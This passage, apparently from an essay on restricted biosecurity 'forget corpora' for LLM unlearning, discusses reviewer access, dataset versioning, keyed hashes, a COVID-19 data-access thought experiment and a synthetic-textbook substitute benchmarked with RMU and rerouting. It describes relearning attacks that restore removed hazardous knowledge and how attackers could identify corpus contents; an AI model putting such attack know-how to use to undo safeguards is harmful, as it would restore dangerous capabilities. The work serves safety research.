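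Owners are also poorly placed to judge access requests from applicants who want to show that the corpus is badly made. Someone outside the team should decide these requests, which will probably be rare.

### Reviewers, lost owners and changing versions

Peer reviewers are usually anonymous, but to access a dataset that requires manual approval, they must give their names to its owner, who may be an author of the paper under review. Few reviewers will give up their anonymity, sign a data use agreement and set up secure storage for an unpaid task due in three weeks. They are more likely to trust the results without checking them, or to mark the paper down because they can't check them.

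A conference can solve much of this by acting as a go-between. The authors give a program chair access, and the chair passes it to one reviewer without telling the authors who the reviewer is. For highly sensitive text, the chair could instead ask a trusted specialist to inspect the corpus and answer the reviewers' questions. The machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML issue new author instructions each year, so a team should check the current rules on reviewer access before restricting data that a submission depends on.

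After publication, the main danger to a restricted dataset is neglect. Researchers change jobs, grants end, and the address for requesting access stops working without anyone noticing. An open dataset can survive this because hundreds of people have copies. The terms of a restricted one usually forbid sharing copies, so the agreement that prevents leaks can also leave later researchers without the data, even when the papers it was made from are still in libraries.

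Changes to the data can be as damaging as its loss. Li and colleagues dated their revisions to the public questions, so a reader can match a score to a version. The collection gives only the date of the latest update for the forget corpora. Suppose one laboratory got the biology papers through SecureBio's form in 2024 and another got them from Hugging Face in 2026. They could compare row counts, but equal counts would not show that the text was the same. If their results differed, they would first have to rule out a difference in the data, which would be tedious without a published identifier such as a checksum.

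### The COVID-19 thought experiment

These problems are mostly inconveniences for AI researchers, but in medicine, delayed access could lead to deaths. In March 2026, Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia asked in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* how the Biosecurity Data Levels would have worked at the start of the pandemic.

Turner imagines that much of the early laboratory data on the virus's mutations would have been in the top two levels. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

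Bloomfield and colleagues' exception for outbreaks would depend on expert panels. Turner objects that in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread, the panel might not yet have met. Turner admires the proposal and raises this as a practical difficulty rather than a reason to reject it. Turner thinks the hardest part is that open data matters most when the security case for restricting it is strongest.

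The best reply is that the exception requires only an outbreak, not a declared pandemic. Doctors in Wuhan were already treating a cluster of cases when scientists sequenced the virus, so a panel with the authority to act could have done so in January, had one existed. The first genome was only a sequence, so it would also have faced lighter controls than the later experiments. A managed system should also approve users such as vaccine developers in advance.

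This answers a good part of the objection, but it relies on a committee acting quickly under great uncertainty, and committees are often slow. A safer rule would lift restrictions automatically for, say, 90 days whenever health authorities report a new human pathogen, and leave the panel to decide only whether to restore them. A slow decision would then delay the return of the controls rather than work on a vaccine. However, everyone, including people with bad intentions, would have access to the data during those 90 days. Approving vaccine developers in advance would avoid that, but it would exclude useful laboratories that nobody had thought to approve.

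The argument applies only weakly to forget corpora, since nobody needs one within hours to stop an epidemic. The nearest equivalent is an emergency in which a developer needs to test a repair after discovering that a widely used open-weight model has lost its safeguard. A corpus owner can prepare for this by approving a few evaluation groups in advance and giving them a phone number for urgent requests.

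### A checklist for keeping results checkable

Owners can reduce most of the other problems for researchers without releasing the text. The table lists the main measures and what each lets an outsider verify.

| Measure | What an outsider can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifiers and hashes | That two laboratories used the same documents | Whether the documents were well chosen |
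| Fixed, numbered versions | Which text produced a given result | Whether an older version had errors |
| Summary statistics | That the size, dates and variety match the paper's description | What the passages contain |
| Released models | Scores, side effects and resistance to attacks | Whether the stated corpus produced the model |
| Expected values | That the code and set-up work | Whether the method works on other data |
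| Evaluation run by the owner | How a new model or method performs on the restricted data | Whether the owner ran the test correctly |
| A deputy custodian | That someone can still answer requests if the owner leaves | Whether the deputy will apply the same standards |
| A date for review | Whether the owner reconsidered on time | Whether the decision was right |

**Hashes** published for every document in a restricted corpus can reveal which documents it contains. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. The documents in the WMDP biology corpus come from a public index, so an attacker could compute the hash of each article in the index and look for matches. Differences in formatting would prevent some matches, but not reliably.

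One hash for the whole corpus avoids this, because nobody can test a single article against it. Its weakness is that a mismatch doesn't show which document differs. Owners can provide that detail safely with keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key:

```python
import hashlib, hmac

def tag(text, key):
    return hmac.new(key, text.encode("utf-8"), hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()
```

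The corpus owner publishes a keyed hash of each document under a random document number and gives the key only to approved recipients. Recipients can then check every document against its hash and state in a paper which ones they used, such as documents 1 to 5,000 of version 2. Outsiders can see whether two papers used the same documents without learning what the documents are. If the key leaks, the keyed hashes become as revealing as ordinary hashes, so the key needs the same protection as the corpus.

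Summary statistics can include the number of documents, their lengths and years, and the share of duplicates. Zhu and colleagues also used Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the passages in a collection are to one another and so describes their variety without revealing any text. More detailed counts by topic are riskier because they may show attackers which subjects the experts thought most important.

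Publishing the separate scores behind any combined one also helps, because readers can then check the arithmetic without seeing the training text. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments on forgetting Harry Potter, a row of results lists the average loss of general ability as 37.9%. The three test scores in the same row fell by only about 3% on average, so either the summary or the scores must be wrong.

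Released models have uses beyond checking a score. Yan and colleagues generated harmless answers for their retain set with Li and colleagues' unlearned Mixtral model and reviewed them by hand, a step that did not require them to request any hazardous documents.

**Expected values** let researchers check that their set-up works before they draw conclusions from it. An owner would publish a script, its settings and the range of scores it should produce, since runs differ by chance. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, RMU's biology score averaged 25.6% over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. A recipient who got 27% would therefore have no reason to worry, but a score of 40% would be reason to look for a mistake.

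People without access can do half of this check. The owner can publish a second set of expected values for a harmless corpus, such as WMDP's physics passages, and outsiders can run the same code on it. If they get the expected scores, the software is probably sound and any remaining doubt concerns the restricted text. The same script could also run Ali and colleagues' automatic check that BioFirewall's released data contains no biological sequences, so that one command tests both the results and the safety of the release.

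**Evaluation run by the dataset's owner** gives outsiders the most information but requires the most trust. Outsiders can easily check the evaluation by submitting the same model twice under different names, or by including an unmodified public model whose behaviour is already known. If identical models get very different scores, something is wrong with the test. The owner should also agree in advance to return every result, including those that make the owner's method look bad.

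The deputy custodian should work at a different institution, hold an encrypted copy and have written permission to approve requests. The custodian and deputy should practise a handover once, because a deputy who has never opened the archive may not discover that the password is missing until the previous owner has left. The public page should show the review date so that people can see when it has passed.

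These steps take little work for a team that already keeps good records. A small team with only a day to spare should freeze the version, publish the single hash and name a deputy, because those are very hard to do after the original researchers leave.

### Replacing the corpus with synthetic text

A substitute that anyone could download would remove most of these problems. Zhu and colleagues tried to make one with a language model, using only the name of a subject as input. Their procedure had GPT-4o-mini write a kind of textbook:

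1. The model names 10 branches of the subject.
2. For each branch it writes 20 key points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. This gives 800 points.
3. It writes five short chapters on each point, or 4,000 in all.
4. A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

They compared this textbook with the official WMDP corpora and with simpler substitutes, on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used three unlearning methods: RMU, the representation rerouting used in circuit breaking, and ELM, which makes a model respond to the forbidden subject as it would to a harmless one. Wikipedia text was the retain corpus throughout. They summarised each result as

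U = −½ · S_f + ½ · S_r

where S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the WMDP questions and S_r is the average percentage change on three general tests. For example, RMU with the official biology corpus cut Mistral's WMDP accuracy from 67.5% to 30.9%, a relative fall of 54.2%, and reduced general ability by 5.2%. That gives 27.1 − 2.6 = 24.5. A model that fell exactly to guessing and lost nothing else would score about 32 in biology and 22 in cybersecurity, where the models knew less to begin with.

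The table averages U over the six combinations of model and method.

| Forget text | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Official WMDP corpus | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Synthetic textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Public text filtered by subject | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Key facts written by GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Hacking-competition write-ups | – | 4.3 |

In biology, the official corpus did better than Zhu and colleagues' textbook in five of the six combinations, so their description of the textbook as comparable to the expert datasets is generous. The difference was large with RMU on Llama-3, where WMDP accuracy fell from 71.0% to 27.8% with the official papers but only to 49.2% with the textbook.

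The averages overstate the textbook's advantage in cybersecurity. The official corpus scored only 2.0 in one combination, where rerouting nearly destroyed Mistral's mathematical ability. Without that combination, the official corpus averages 17.6 and the textbook 16.8. The textbook therefore worked about as well as the official corpus, and it avoided that failure.

Variety in the text seems to explain some of the difference between the subjects. When the researchers dropped the key points and let the model write chapters directly, the biology text became more repetitive and U fell from 17.8 to 13.5. The same change had no real effect in cybersecurity.

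Results also depend on which model generates the text. With rerouting, a biology textbook that Mistral wrote for its own unlearning scored 29.0, almost equal to the official corpus at 29.4 and well above GPT-4o-mini's textbook at 21.5. Llama-3's own textbook scored only 12.7 on Llama-3. A good open-weight generator would make results easier to check, because anyone can keep a copy of it, whereas a company can withdraw a commercial model. But a team would have to test several generators before relying on one.

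The synthetic textbook is a reasonable starting point for researchers who can't get the WMDP papers. Zhu and colleagues released the text and the code, so people without institutional backing can compare unlearning methods on identical data. They should report their results as coming from the synthetic set, not WMDP, because the biology scores differ between the two.

Zhu and colleagues didn't run a relearning test, and it is much less certain that the textbook could replace the corpus in one. Text can be enough for an unlearning method to suppress a subject without containing enough detail to teach it. Their published examples from the biology textbook include a passage on tea in Asian cultures and another on consulting local communities. Two other language models usually rated the textbook's passages as more relevant to the subject than those in the comparison sets, but a passage can be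 relevant to biosecurity and still be useless to an attacker. A developer who tested a safeguard only with such text might wrongly conclude that the safeguard was robust.

Someone with access to the corpus could run a simple experiment that is still missing. They would fine-tune copies of one filtered model on equal amounts of official, synthetic and unrelated text, then compare how much hazardous knowledge returned. If the synthetic text restored as much as the official papers, attackers would have a free substitute and restricting the papers would prevent very little. The owner should then consider opening the corpus.

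If the synthetic text restored little of what unlearning removed, restricting access to the papers would be easier to defend. Most researchers could use the open textbook for unlearning, and only those running relearning tests would need the papers. The owner would review fewer requests, and fewer copies could leak.

Synthetic text works less well for truly sensitive material. A model can write only from information it has or can derive, and a model that could reproduce unpublished hazardous methods would itself need restricting. Even with ordinary subjects, someone should read a sample of the PhD-level chapters before publishing them, in case the generator has included hazardous information.
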